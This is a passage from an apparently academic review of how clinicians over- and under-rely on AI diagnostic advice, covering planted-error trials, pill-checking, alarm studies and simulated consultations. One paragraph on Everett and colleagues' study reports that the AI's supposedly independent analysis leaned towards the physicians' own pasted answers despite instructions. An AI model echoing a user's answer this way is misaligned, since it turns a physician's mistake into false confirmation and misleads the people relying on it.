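Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection to the trial of planted errors. They argue that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, so a drop in scores after wrong AI advice does not show a weakness specific to AI. A misleading referral letter or a confident but mistaken colleague might have had the same effect. They also argue that the aim should be calibration, where trust depends on the quality of the advice, and not blanket skepticism.

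The trial by Gaube and colleagues supports the first part of this argument, since the label on the advice made no significant difference to accuracy. But the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the labels had equal effects. For the internal and emergency physicians, the margin of error is wide enough that the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice could have been roughly half as large under one label as under the other, on the log-odds scale. The breast screening study described earlier did find a difference, with second readers recovering more often from a mistaken AI opinion than from a colleague's.

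Changing the label also measures only the effect of the label. The advice attributed to Dr. Johnson and to CHEST-AI had the same text, timing and claimed track record. In a hospital, advice from a colleague and from an AI system would differ in ways that could matter more than the name. A doctor usually consults a colleague about a few difficult cases, and the colleague can express uncertainty and answer questions. An AI system may comment on every patient before the doctor has looked. If doctors over-rely on AI because its advice comes first or includes no uncertainty, an experiment that presents the human adviser's advice in the same way will not detect that effect.

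The trial of planted errors would be more informative with an added arm in which the same errors came from a human. If physicians lost as many points when the flawed recommendation came from a named specialist as when it came from ChatGPT, Zwaan and colleagues would be right, and hospitals could concentrate on teaching doctors to appraise advice in general. If they lost more with ChatGPT, some of the effect would be due to automation. Testing whether wrong advice is worse than no advice would still require an unaided group. A complete trial would therefore have five arms: no advice, right and wrong advice from an AI, and right and wrong advice from a human.

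Rough arithmetic on the results of Jabbour and colleagues can test the second part of the objection, about calibration. A clinician who ignored the AI would stay at the baseline accuracy of 73%. One who used it would gain 2.9 percentage points on patients for whom the model worked normally and lose 11.3 points on patients for whom it was biased. Ignoring the AI is therefore better only if the model is biased for more than about 20% of patients (2.9 ÷ 14.2). If the model fails less often than that, ignoring it would lead to fewer correct diagnoses overall. It would still protect the patients for whom the model is biased. These patients may all belong to one group, such as the very old, and an average over all patients would not show how the AI affects them.

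The physicians in the trial of planted errors had spent 20 hours learning about LLMs, including how to evaluate their output, but the errors still affected their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have reduced the errors' effect without eliminating it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the same team, tested prompts meant to encourage checking.

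### When access to a better model does not help

Trials without planted errors have raised the opposite worry, that doctors fail to use good advice. The best-known is Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). In late 2023 they randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work through up to six difficult vignettes in an hour, either with conventional resources alone or with those plus GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so the model could not have seen them in training. Qazi and colleagues later used much the same scoring system.

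The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone three times on each vignette, and its median score was 92%.

The trial is weak evidence of under-reliance because it does not show that the physicians received good advice. Many people took the result to mean that the physicians saw the right answer and rejected it, which may be true. But the researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds and entered the full text of each case with it, while the physicians had no training in prompting and could use the chatbot however they liked. Some may have typed a narrow question and received a narrow answer that did not include the correct diagnosis.

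The scoring may also have favored the model. Participants earned points for writing out the evidence for and against three diagnoses, which an LLM does quickly and at length, while a physician with ten minutes per case may know more than they write down. GPT-4's 16-point advantage over the physicians without it was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points. Goh and colleagues could use the saved chat transcripts to count the cases in which GPT-4 gave the best diagnosis and the physician chose another. This would give them something close to an under-reliance rate, but without the physicians' first answers, it would miss those who had switched to GPT-4's diagnosis.

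Later trials suggest that much of the difficulty was in getting the AI to produce good advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 US physicians on the same six vignettes with a customized version of GPT-4. A facilitator showed participants how to paste in the whole case, and the system produced a ranked list of diagnoses with comments. Physicians who consulted it from the start scored 85%. Those who first wrote down their own answers scored 75% before seeing the AI's response and 82% after. Neither group's final score differed significantly from the model's score when it worked alone.

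The large gain among trained physicians in Pakistan also supports this, though they had more room to improve because their unaided average was 42.6%. GPT-4o alone still outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 points, and under-reliance could explain some of that gap.

Recording physicians' first answers made the gain in Everett and colleagues' second workflow easier to interpret. But the physicians pasted those answers into the system together with the case, and the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, seemed to lean towards them despite instructions to analyze the case first. If the AI repeats a physician's mistake, its analysis looks like a second opinion confirming that mistake. A physician who then keeps the wrong answer has followed the AI, but a researcher who assumed that the AI had given its usual advice would wrongly count this as under-reliance.

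Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, kept the two sets of answers separate. Their study was not a randomized trial, but it provides the rates that the trials lack. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw the answer of an LLM called CORA and the sources it cited, and could then change their own answers. CORA produced its answers without seeing theirs. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

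The physicians were initially right and CORA wrong in 48 cases, and they abandoned the right answer in 17 of them, an over-reliance rate of 35%. They were initially wrong and CORA right in 171 cases, and they failed to adopt the right answer in 61, an under-reliance rate of 36%. The rates are almost equal, but under-reliance led to more than three times as many wrong answers because CORA was usually right. The counts imply that it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so accepting its answer every time would have scored about five points higher than the physicians' final answers.

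Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer, and the physicians were more likely to adopt answers they thought were supported. When CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of the relevant cases if they thought at least one source supported it, and in 34% if they thought none did. Relying on the sources was sensible, since CORA was right more often when its sources seemed to support it. But this approach failed badly when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. Physicians then gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when CORA was wrong and no source seemed to support it.

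Reverse causation may explain part of that contrast, because physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive were probably readier to see support for it in the sources. To measure how much the citations themselves mislead, researchers could randomly assign physicians to see the same wrong answers with or without supportive-looking sources.

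## How trust and reliance change after AI errors

Most of the studies above combine each clinician's decisions across a set of cases into an average, which doesn't show how those decisions change from one case to the next. But a clinician who uses an AI system every day sees it fail, and each failure may change how the clinician treats the next suggestion. Some clinicians will learn which outputs to doubt, and some may not. Others may become so wary that they reject correct suggestions too, which is called compensatory skepticism.

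### How much one error should matter

Judging whether a clinician has overreacted to an AI error requires a standard for a reasonable reaction. Suppose a pharmacist has seen an AI system get 18 of 20 cases right and puts its accuracy at 90%. An error on the next case would lower that estimate to 85.7% (18 of 21), a drop of 4.3 percentage points, while a correct answer would raise it to 90.5% (19 of 21), a gain of only 0.5 points. Someone who simply keeps count should therefore react nine times as strongly to the error, so trust that falls fast and recovers slowly is not in itself a sign of overcorrection. The reaction should also shrink with experience, and after 200 cases at the same accuracy, one error should lower the estimate by less than half a percentage point.

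Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, measured how trust changed from case to case. Fifty US pharmacists each completed 200 checks with AI help, comparing a photograph of the pills in a vial with a reference image and accepting or rejecting the vial. After each check, the screen showed whether the AI had been right, and the pharmacists rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. The AI is normally right 98.5% of the time, but the researchers selected images on which it was right only about 79% of the time.

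Pharmacists' trust changed by an average of 15.8 points after an AI error and 3.0 points after a correct output. Much of this imbalance, which Kim and colleagues call a negativity bias, would appear without any bias. If a tool is right 79% of the time, someone who bases their trust on a count of its correct and incorrect outputs should react about 3.8 times as strongly to an error as to a correct output (79 ÷ 21), and the pharmacists reacted 5.3 times as strongly.

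The size of the changes suggests that the pharmacists gave far too much weight to the latest case, whether the AI got it right or wrong. After 50 cases, a failure should lower an accuracy estimate based on counts of successes and failures by about 1.5 points, and a success should raise it by about 0.4. However, a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy and may partly reflect irritation. The pharmacists' reactions also weakened by about 0.4 points with each further error.

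### What false alarms and misses do

How a clinician should reasonably react to an AI error also depends on the kind of error. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency not to act while it is silent. In breast screening, a radiologist complies by recalling a woman whose mammogram the AI has marked, and relies by clearing a woman whose mammogram it has left unmarked. This meaning of "reliance" is narrower than in "over-reliance" and "under-reliance", which cover both responses, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for it.

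In theory, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance with the AI's marks, and misses should mainly reduce reliance on the absence of marks. A radiologist who learns that the AI missed a cancer has reason to search unmarked mammograms more carefully but no reason to dismiss its marks. After several false marks, it can be sensible to give the next one less weight, even though this will sometimes mean dismissing a real cancer.

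People do not always keep compliance and reliance separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but never missed a failure, and a fourth had one that missed 32 failures but never gave a false alarm. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

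As predicted, students whose alarm missed failures agreed with its silence less often when the silence was correct, in 82% of cases compared with 93% for students with a perfect alarm. False alarms affected how students responded to both alarms and silence. Students whose system gave false alarms could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent, but they handled the joystick worse during silent periods than students with a perfect alarm did, presumably because they kept checking the gauge.

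Even so, these students rarely dismissed a correct alarm. Nearly half of their alarms were false (32 of 72), but they agreed with 93% of the correct ones, compared with 96% among students whose alarm was perfect. The false alarms took up their attention and made them worse at telling real failures from false alarms.

A newer experiment fits the original theory better. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, asked 68 people to monitor simulated drones with a collision warning system whose false alarms and misses were equally noticeable. Participants complied less with the system prone to false alarms and relied less on the silence of the one prone to misses. In older experiments, false alarms may have done wider damage partly because they are easier to notice. Trust ratings fell by similar amounts with both systems, so a trust questionnaire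 would not have revealed the difference in behavior.

*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pill-checking experiment in which pharmacists also kept acting on correct alarms. The 30 pharmacists checked 100 vials with an AI that correctly flagged 22 wrongly filled vials, falsely flagged 16 correct ones and missed 2. Some also saw a plot of how certain the AI was. Trust fell more after misses than after false alarms, as one might expect when a miss can send a patient home with the wrong drug. The difference was significant only for pharmacists who saw the plot, and it is based on only two misses per person.

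A companion paper, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, reports that when the AI correctly flagged a wrong drug, the pharmacists rejected the vial 96.1% of the time with the plot and 91.8% without it, compared with 81.2% when they worked without AI. False alarms made up 42% of the flags, but the pharmacists still benefited from the correct ones. They could check each flag within seconds by comparing two pictures. A sepsis risk score cannot be checked this way, and a clinician who cannot tell a false alarm from a real one may have to ignore both or act on both.

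### Avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err

The best-known evidence of overcorrection comes from non-clinicians. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake. Participants chose whether to tie their incentives to an algorithm's future predictions or to a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

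This is harder to excuse than the pharmacists' swings in trust, because watching the two forecasters made participants more likely to choose the worse one, even though it gave them the information they needed to choose correctly.

The result may not carry over to clinicians reviewing AI outputs, because the participants had to accept one forecaster's predictions in advance, whereas a clinician can judge each suggestion separately and reject any of them. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* cites later work by the same team in which even slight control over an imperfect algorithm made people less averse to it, and describes resistance to AI advice as "neither universal nor stable". The physicians studied by Gaube and colleagues showed no aversion to AI-labeled advice in their diagnoses, but the trial did not test how they responded to earlier mistakes.

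### Doctors whose patients contradicted the AI

Clinicians can overcorrect only if they notice that the AI was wrong, and doctors may not notice even when they see the evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor saw the AI's label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

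The labels had no bearing on patients' chance of recovery. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well in both groups, and in the second it had no effect in either. After the last patient, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1: effective drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
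|---|---|---|
| Doctors in the analysis | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Share of "high sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

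In both experiments, the doctors gave the drug more often to patients labeled highly sensitive and judged it about 20 points more effective for them. In the first, they rated the drug's effectiveness almost exactly right for the "low sensitivity" patients but overrated it for the others. In the second, they also failed to see that the drug was useless.

The doctors' treatment decisions helped make the AI's labels look right. In the first experiment, treating 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of the "low sensitivity" patients would lead to recovery in about 65% and 48% of them, respectively. A doctor who noticed only each group's recovery rate would conclude that the AI was correct. To discover that it was wrong, the doctor had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients, but the typical doctor left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated.

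In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whatever the doctor did, so overall recovery cannot explain its result. But because the doctors treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, they saw about 16 of them take the drug and recover, compared with about 8 in the other group. Vinas and colleagues think that frequent treatment combined with frequent recovery creates an illusion that the drug works.

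Because the doctors rated effectiveness only at the end, the experiments cannot rule out that they started with more faith in the labels and lost some of it. Each doctor also had little evidence. In the first experiment, a typical doctor treated 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and a gap of 14 percentage points between the two groups' recovery rates could easily arise by chance. A doctor who began with reasonable confidence in the AI would need stronger evidence to abandon it. But chance should favor neither label, so the average difference across more than 100 doctors must come from the labels.

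The doctors were not told whether anyone had tested the AI, and Vinas and colleagues suspect that most assumed it had been validated. They were recruited through an online survey platform and reported their own profession. In practice, doctors also know much more about their patients than a single label, which could help them spot a false classification or give them more ways to explain away a failure.

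### Nurses who were told after every case

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) told participants after each case whether the AI's recommendation had been correct. This made the AI's errors much easier to recognize than in the previous study, where doctors had to work them out from a series of outcomes. In this pilot study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians read 21 vignettes, accepted or rejected a recommendation for each one and rated it on a seven-point trust scale. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants won points for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, and lost points for the opposite.

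Before they saw the feedback, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations, and they failed to accept 16% of the correct ones, or 13% excluding cases where they ran out of time. The tool was right 48% of the time, and participants accepted 66% of its recommendations overall.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two series of vignettes. Trust declined by 0.056 points per vignette in series A, or about 1.1 points from start to finish, but did not decline in series B. Both series contained 11 wrong recommendations, so errors alone cannot explain the decline in series A. The series also differed in their patients, the order of the later errors and the use of a 45-second limit in series B only, and the effects of these differences cannot be separated.

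A sudden fall in trust is also easy to misread. In both series, the first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. In series A, average trust fell from 5.4 on the fourth vignette to 3.6 on the fifth. Participants rated the fifth recommendation before learning that it was wrong, so they were responding to a recommendation that looked doubtful rather than to a known error.

If errors had made these clinicians more skeptical, they should have accepted fewer recommendations as the series went on. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation, but participants accepted 51% of the later wrong ones. When both series returned to a correct recommendation on vignette 17, 53 participants (78%) accepted it, compared with 84% for correct recommendations overall. The difference is about four people, and vignette 17 may have been harder than the others. These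 comparisons don't suggest strong compensatory skepticism, but they aren't a proper test of it because the researchers did not show the same vignettes with and without earlier errors.

### An experiment on the order of suggestions

An older experiment varied the order of correct and wrong suggestions while keeping the cases the same. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) gave 38 Dutch internal medicine residents eight written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis. Half of the residents saw four correct suggestions followed by four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. The researchers expected residents who had just seen four wrong suggestions to reject more of the correct ones.

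Residents who saw the wrong suggestions first accepted the correct ones about as often as residents who saw the correct ones first, averaging 3.16 of four compared with 3.21. Seeing four correct suggestions first also didn't make residents more likely to accept wrong ones. They rejected an average of 2.53 wrong suggestions, compared with 2.16 for residents who saw the wrong ones first.

With 19 residents in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The comparison of correct suggestions is uncertain by about 16 percentage points in either direction. The suggestions also did not come from an AI, and the paper describes no feedback on which were wrong. Residents could react only to the errors they caught, and they accepted about four in ten of the wrong suggestions. The result is therefore stronger evidence that undetected errors do not cause distrust than it is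 that known errors do not cause distrust.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch and learn from

Clinicians in these experiments saw the AI fail often, in 18% to 52% of cases in the studies by Kim and Choudhury and their colleagues, and learned of each failure within seconds. Learning about an AI's errors is much harder in a clinic. If 10,000 women attend breast screening and 40 have cancer, a hypothetical AI that marks 36 of the cancers and 5% of the healthy women leaves 9,466 women unmarked. Four of those women have cancer, or about one in 2,400.

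A radiologist who searches every unmarked mammogram thoroughly will therefore search more than 2,000 of them for each cancer that the AI missed. The search will almost never find a cancer, and the radiologist's attention is likely to drift. If the radiologist reads 5,000 of these mammograms a year, only two would contain a cancer that the AI had missed. A radiologist who caught 39% of these cancers, as the typical reader in Taib and colleagues' experiment did, would find less than one a year. The rest would remain undetected until the women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening, and the radiologist might never hear about them.

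Over-reliance is hard for readers to detect in themselves, because a reader who passes every case the AI passes will not discover what the AI misses. Under-reliance is also hard to detect. If a radiologist dismisses a correct AI mark, the patient has no further tests, so the radiologist does not find out that the mark was right.

Most of the feedback that radiologists get promptly is about false alarms. In the example, 498 of the 534 women whom the AI marks do not have cancer, because cancer is so rare. A radiologist who recalls them all will see many false alarms and may conclude that the marks are worthless, even though the AI is working as designed. Ordinary experience could therefore make the same radiologist skeptical of marks and complacent about unmarked images.

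To correct either habit, a clinician would need to learn what happened to patients who had no further tests, and to learn this for enough of them to see a pattern. An AI that misses 10% of cancers would miss about two of the roughly 20 that this radiologist reads in a year, and one that misses 30% would miss about six. Even with complete feedback, chance could obscure that difference for a year or more, and the hospital might have updated the software by then.

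Laboratory results may also poorly predict how strongly clinicians react to the rare errors they notice. Kim, Rowell and colleagues point out that an error by a highly accurate system may be more noticeable and unexpected. One missed cancer that ends in a complaint could affect a radiologist far more than 20 misidentified pills affect a pharmacist in an online task.

### Whether errors make clinicians reject correct advice

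Clinicians' stated trust falls after AI errors, at least briefly, but it is a weak guide to what they do. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study trusted wrong recommendations less but accepted half of them. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither doctors' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this AI's reliability significantly predicted how often they gave the drug. Chancey and Handley propose in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* that trust affects behaviour only when people face a clear choice and have something at risk. Online vignettes give participants a clear choice but little risk, so the link between trust and behaviour could be stronger in a hospital.

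Clinicians do reject correct AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists were initially wrong and the AI right in 1,384 decisions, and they switched to the right answer in only 139, an under-reliance rate of 90%. Endoscopists in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. That paper suggests algorithm aversion as a possible reason but did not test it. Confidence in one's own judgment would produce the same results, as would the general tendency to underweight AI that Agarwal and colleagues found in radiologists. None of these studies compared clinicians who had seen the AI fail with similar clinicians who had not.

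The best behavioural evidence that errors cause people to reject good advice still comes from people outside medicine. Dietvorst's participants chose a worse forecaster after seeing the better one make errors, and the members of the public tested by von Felten and colleagues kept far more of their wrong answers when an AI was obviously biased towards one disease. Among clinicians, the residents accepted correct suggestions just as often after four wrong ones, and the pharmacists acted on nearly all correct flags despite many false ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham's radiologists rejected fewer of the AI's positive results in the second year than at the start, although they must have seen some of its errors by then.

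It is therefore plausible but unproven that AI errors cause compensatory skepticism in clinicians. The evidence for over-reliance is much stronger, since clinicians in several of these experiments kept following an AI after it failed repeatedly. But only the experiment with 38 residents showed clinicians the same correct suggestions with and without earlier errors, and it could have missed a 15-percentage-point drop in acceptance.

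## Simulated consultations and simulated wards

In most of the experiments so far, clinicians received the facts of a case as an image or a page of text. A doctor in a clinic has to find those facts, and an AI suggestion can influence which ones the doctor looks for. Suppose a woman comes in with chest pain, and early in the conversation the AI suggests acid reflux. The doctor asks about meals and heartburn, and never learns about the long flight and swollen calf that would have pointed to a clot in the lung. A written vignette would have mentioned the calf, so an experiment that used one could not detect this kind of over-reliance.

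Simulation trials let clinicians question, examine and treat a simulated patient without putting a real one at risk. The simulated patient may be an actor, a mannequin or a computer program that speaks. Researchers can add a time limit, interruptions or colleagues. In *Human-AI teaming*, for example, 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses worked in 45 teams of four, each with an AI agent, to treat a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition. Researchers also know the right diagnosis because they chose the case, whereas in a real clinic it may not be known for months.

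### Family doctors and virtual patients

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes the simulation closest to an ordinary consultation. Thirteen family physicians from Madrid's public health service, working from home, each held 20 spoken consultations with virtual patients. The language model GPT-4o played the patients, answering questions about symptoms and reporting the results of physical examinations and simple tests, but it declined requests for scans and laboratory work. The cases came from a pool of 40 that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty.

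A computer randomly assigned each consultation to one of two conditions. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. In the other 120, the physicians saw no suggestions. In both conditions, they were told not to use any other diagnostic aid. At the end of each consultation, they submitted up to three diagnoses.

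After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among the three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 2.7 to 22.6). Assisted consultations lasted six minutes on average, about 35 seconds longer than unassisted ones.

Allowing three diagnoses makes it easier for the AI to help. A physician can keep a favourite in first place and fill the other two places from the AI's list, without judging whether the AI is right. When only the first diagnosis counted, the adjusted gain was 9.2 points, with a confidence interval from −1.0 to 20.1. Cusacovich and colleagues argue, reasonably, for the longer list because a family doctor uses it to decide which tests to order. The gain was also measured against physicians who could not look anything up. In a real surgery they could check a guideline or ask a colleague,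 so the AI would probably add less.

The AI seemed to help most on hard cases. It raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of consultations and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest. However, the researchers measured a case's difficulty by how often unassisted physicians failed on it, and each case had only about three unassisted consultations. Chance could therefore have produced much of this pattern, as it did when researchers measured radiologists' skill and improvement on the same X-rays.

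Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, licensed the software for the study and is listed among the authors' affiliations. The researchers did not register the trial in advance, but they published the protocol, the data from all 260 consultations and the analysis code, so others can check the results.

### Subtracting the mistakes that physicians would have made anyway

The AI's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations, and in 29 of those 51 (57%), the physician's first diagnosis matched the AI's error. Some of these matches may not reflect over-reliance, because a hard case can mislead a physician and an AI in the same way. For example, if a patient with a rare autoimmune disease describes what sounds like influenza, both may independently diagnose influenza.

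Other studies deal with this by recording the clinician's answer before showing the AI's. That is difficult in a live consultation, because the AI's suggestions start to appear while the physician is still asking questions. Stopping the conversation to ask for a provisional diagnosis could also anchor the physician to that diagnosis.

Cusacovich and colleagues also ran the assistant during the unassisted consultations but kept its suggestions off the screen. Hospitals can test new software on real patients in a similar way by running the AI in the background, which *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* calls using it as a "ghost reader".

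The hidden suggestion was wrong in 47 of the 120 unassisted consultations, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the error in 19 of them (40%). These physicians could not have copied the AI. Their 40% therefore estimates how often a physician and the AI make the same mistake independently, and subtracting it leaves the effect of seeing the suggestion:

29 ÷ 51 − 19 ÷ 47 = 57% − 40% ≈ 16 percentage points

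In about 21 of the 51 assisted consultations, clinicians would have made the same mistake as the AI even without seeing its suggestion. Showing the suggestion therefore accounts for only about 8 of the 29 matches. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, researchers might have attributed all 29 to the AI.

After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gap was 17.0 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). Ninety-eight consultations are too few to determine whether displaying a wrong suggestion does no harm, or even prevents a few errors, or whether it nearly doubles the share of consultations that end in the AI's mistake.

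An earlier analysis of the same consultations found a statistically significant over-reliance effect. In that preprint, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), *A Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the odds of matching a wrong suggestion were 1.94 times as high when physicians could see it (95% confidence interval, 1.11 to 3.41). The published paper gives a similar ratio, 2.08, but its wider interval (0.89 to 5.19) includes no effect, so citing the preprint as proof of over-reliance would be misleading. The benefit in accuracy also fell from about 15 points in the preprint to 12 in the published paper, which calls the comparison condition "resource-restricted" instead of "usual care".

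The published counts contain more information about reliance. Without the assistant, physicians made 61 correct first diagnoses, 47 of which matched a correct AI suggestion. With it, they made 79, of which 73 matched. If every correct diagnosis counted as a match whenever the AI was also right, the remaining 14 and 6 must come from consultations in which the AI was wrong. The table gives the other counts, calculated by subtraction.

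| First diagnosis | AI's suggestion hidden | AI's suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong** | **47 consultations** | **51 consultations** |
| Same mistake as the AI | 19 (40%) | 29 (57%) |
| A different mistake | 14 (30%) | 16 (31%) |
| Correct | 14 (30%) | 6 (12%) |
| **AI right** | **73 consultations** | **89 consultations** |
| Correct | 47 (64%) | 73 (82%) |
| Wrong | 26 (36%) | 16 (18%) |

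When the AI was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 30% to 12%, while the share of wrong diagnoses that differed from the AI's stayed about the same. So it seems that most physicians who adopted the AI's mistake would otherwise have been right. Losing correct diagnoses is more worrying than swapping one wrong diagnosis for another, but the match rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

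The same figures give rough versions of the two rates defined at the start. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians lost about 60% of the correct diagnoses they would have made alone (18 of 30 points). When it was right, they corrected only about half of their mistakes (18 of 36 points), so under-reliance was about 50%. These are net figures for the group, so they don't show which physicians changed their minds. The counts are also very small, since about 15 of the 51 diagnoses would have been correct at the unassisted rate and 6 were. With 13 physicians and a calculation made after the fact, the result justifies only running a larger trial.

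Subtraction has another weakness, which a larger trial would not remove. Random assignment makes the 140 and the 120 consultations comparable on average, but the calculation uses only those in which the AI was wrong, and the display may have influenced when that happened. The AI's only input is the conversation, which the display can change. A physician who sees "reflux" on the screen and asks about heartburn may give the AI more evidence for reflux, while a physician with a blank screen may ask a question whose answer corrects the AI. The 51 visible errors and the 47 hidden ones could therefore be different kinds of error.

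Researchers could break this loop by fixing a wrong suggestion for each case in advance and randomizing only whether the physician sees it. This would make the simulation less realistic, because a fixed suggestion cannot change in response to what the patient has just said, and a physician may notice.

### A right category and a wrong decision

Cusacovich and colleagues recorded diagnoses but not what the physicians would have done next. An AI could affect a treatment decision without affecting the diagnosis, or the reverse. The study of radiology residents mentioned earlier, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, recorded both. Twenty residents read 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The estimate was right in one version of each case and deliberately wrong in the other, and each resident saw only one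 version. For each case, the residents chose a BI-RADS category and then a plan: annual screening, early follow-up, more imaging or a biopsy.

The paper reports that when the AI was wrong, residents who had chosen the right category picked a plan that fitted the AI's error in 19.4% of cases. For example, a resident might correctly rate a lump as suspicious, but see an estimated cancer risk of 20% and recommend follow-up instead of a biopsy. The opposite combination, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3%. The paper describes this as a delegation of responsibility, in which residents classify a finding themselves but let the AI decide what to do about it.

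The idea is plausible, but those two percentages do not fit the paper's other results. Of the 150 answers given with a wrong estimate, 93 had the right category and 101 had the right plan. If 18 of the 93 (19.4%) had a wrong plan, the other 75 were right on both, so the remaining 26 right plans must have come with a wrong category. On a simple count of right and wrong answers, a right plan with a wrong category, supposedly the rare combination, was therefore more common than a right category with a wrong plan (26 answers against 18). The percentages may cover only certain kinds of mismatch, but they do not support the conclusion as they stand.

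The overall scores are a better guide. When the estimate was wrong instead of right, the share of correct plans fell from 84.0% to 67.3% (16.7 percentage points), and the share of correct categories fell from 72.7% to 62.0% (10.7 points). Among early-stage residents, the drops were 32 and 19 points, respectively. Plans may therefore be more vulnerable than categories, though the six-point difference between the overall drops could easily be due to chance.

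The residents saw the AI's estimate from the start, so the study also cannot show that any of them changed a plan. Although the paper describes the study as a simulation, the residents read text descriptions on an unsupervised online form, gathered no information themselves, and had no time limit. The study is therefore more like the vignette trials than a simulated clinic.

### Unsafe doses in intensive care

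In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) at Imperial College London had 38 intensive-care physicians treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room contained a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a member of the research team. For each patient, the physician prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and the physician could revise the prescription.

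The researchers wrote the supposed AI recommendations themselves, one safe and one unsafe for each patient, and the unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The first was always safe, to establish some trust, and the order of the rest varied. After revising the prescription, physicians said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

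The physicians stopped 29% of the safe recommendations and 83% of the unsafe ones, so about one unsafe recommendation in six would have gone ahead. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts physicians who did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Such a request is weak evidence that they had spotted the danger, since physicians also asked for help in 36% of cases after a safe recommendation.

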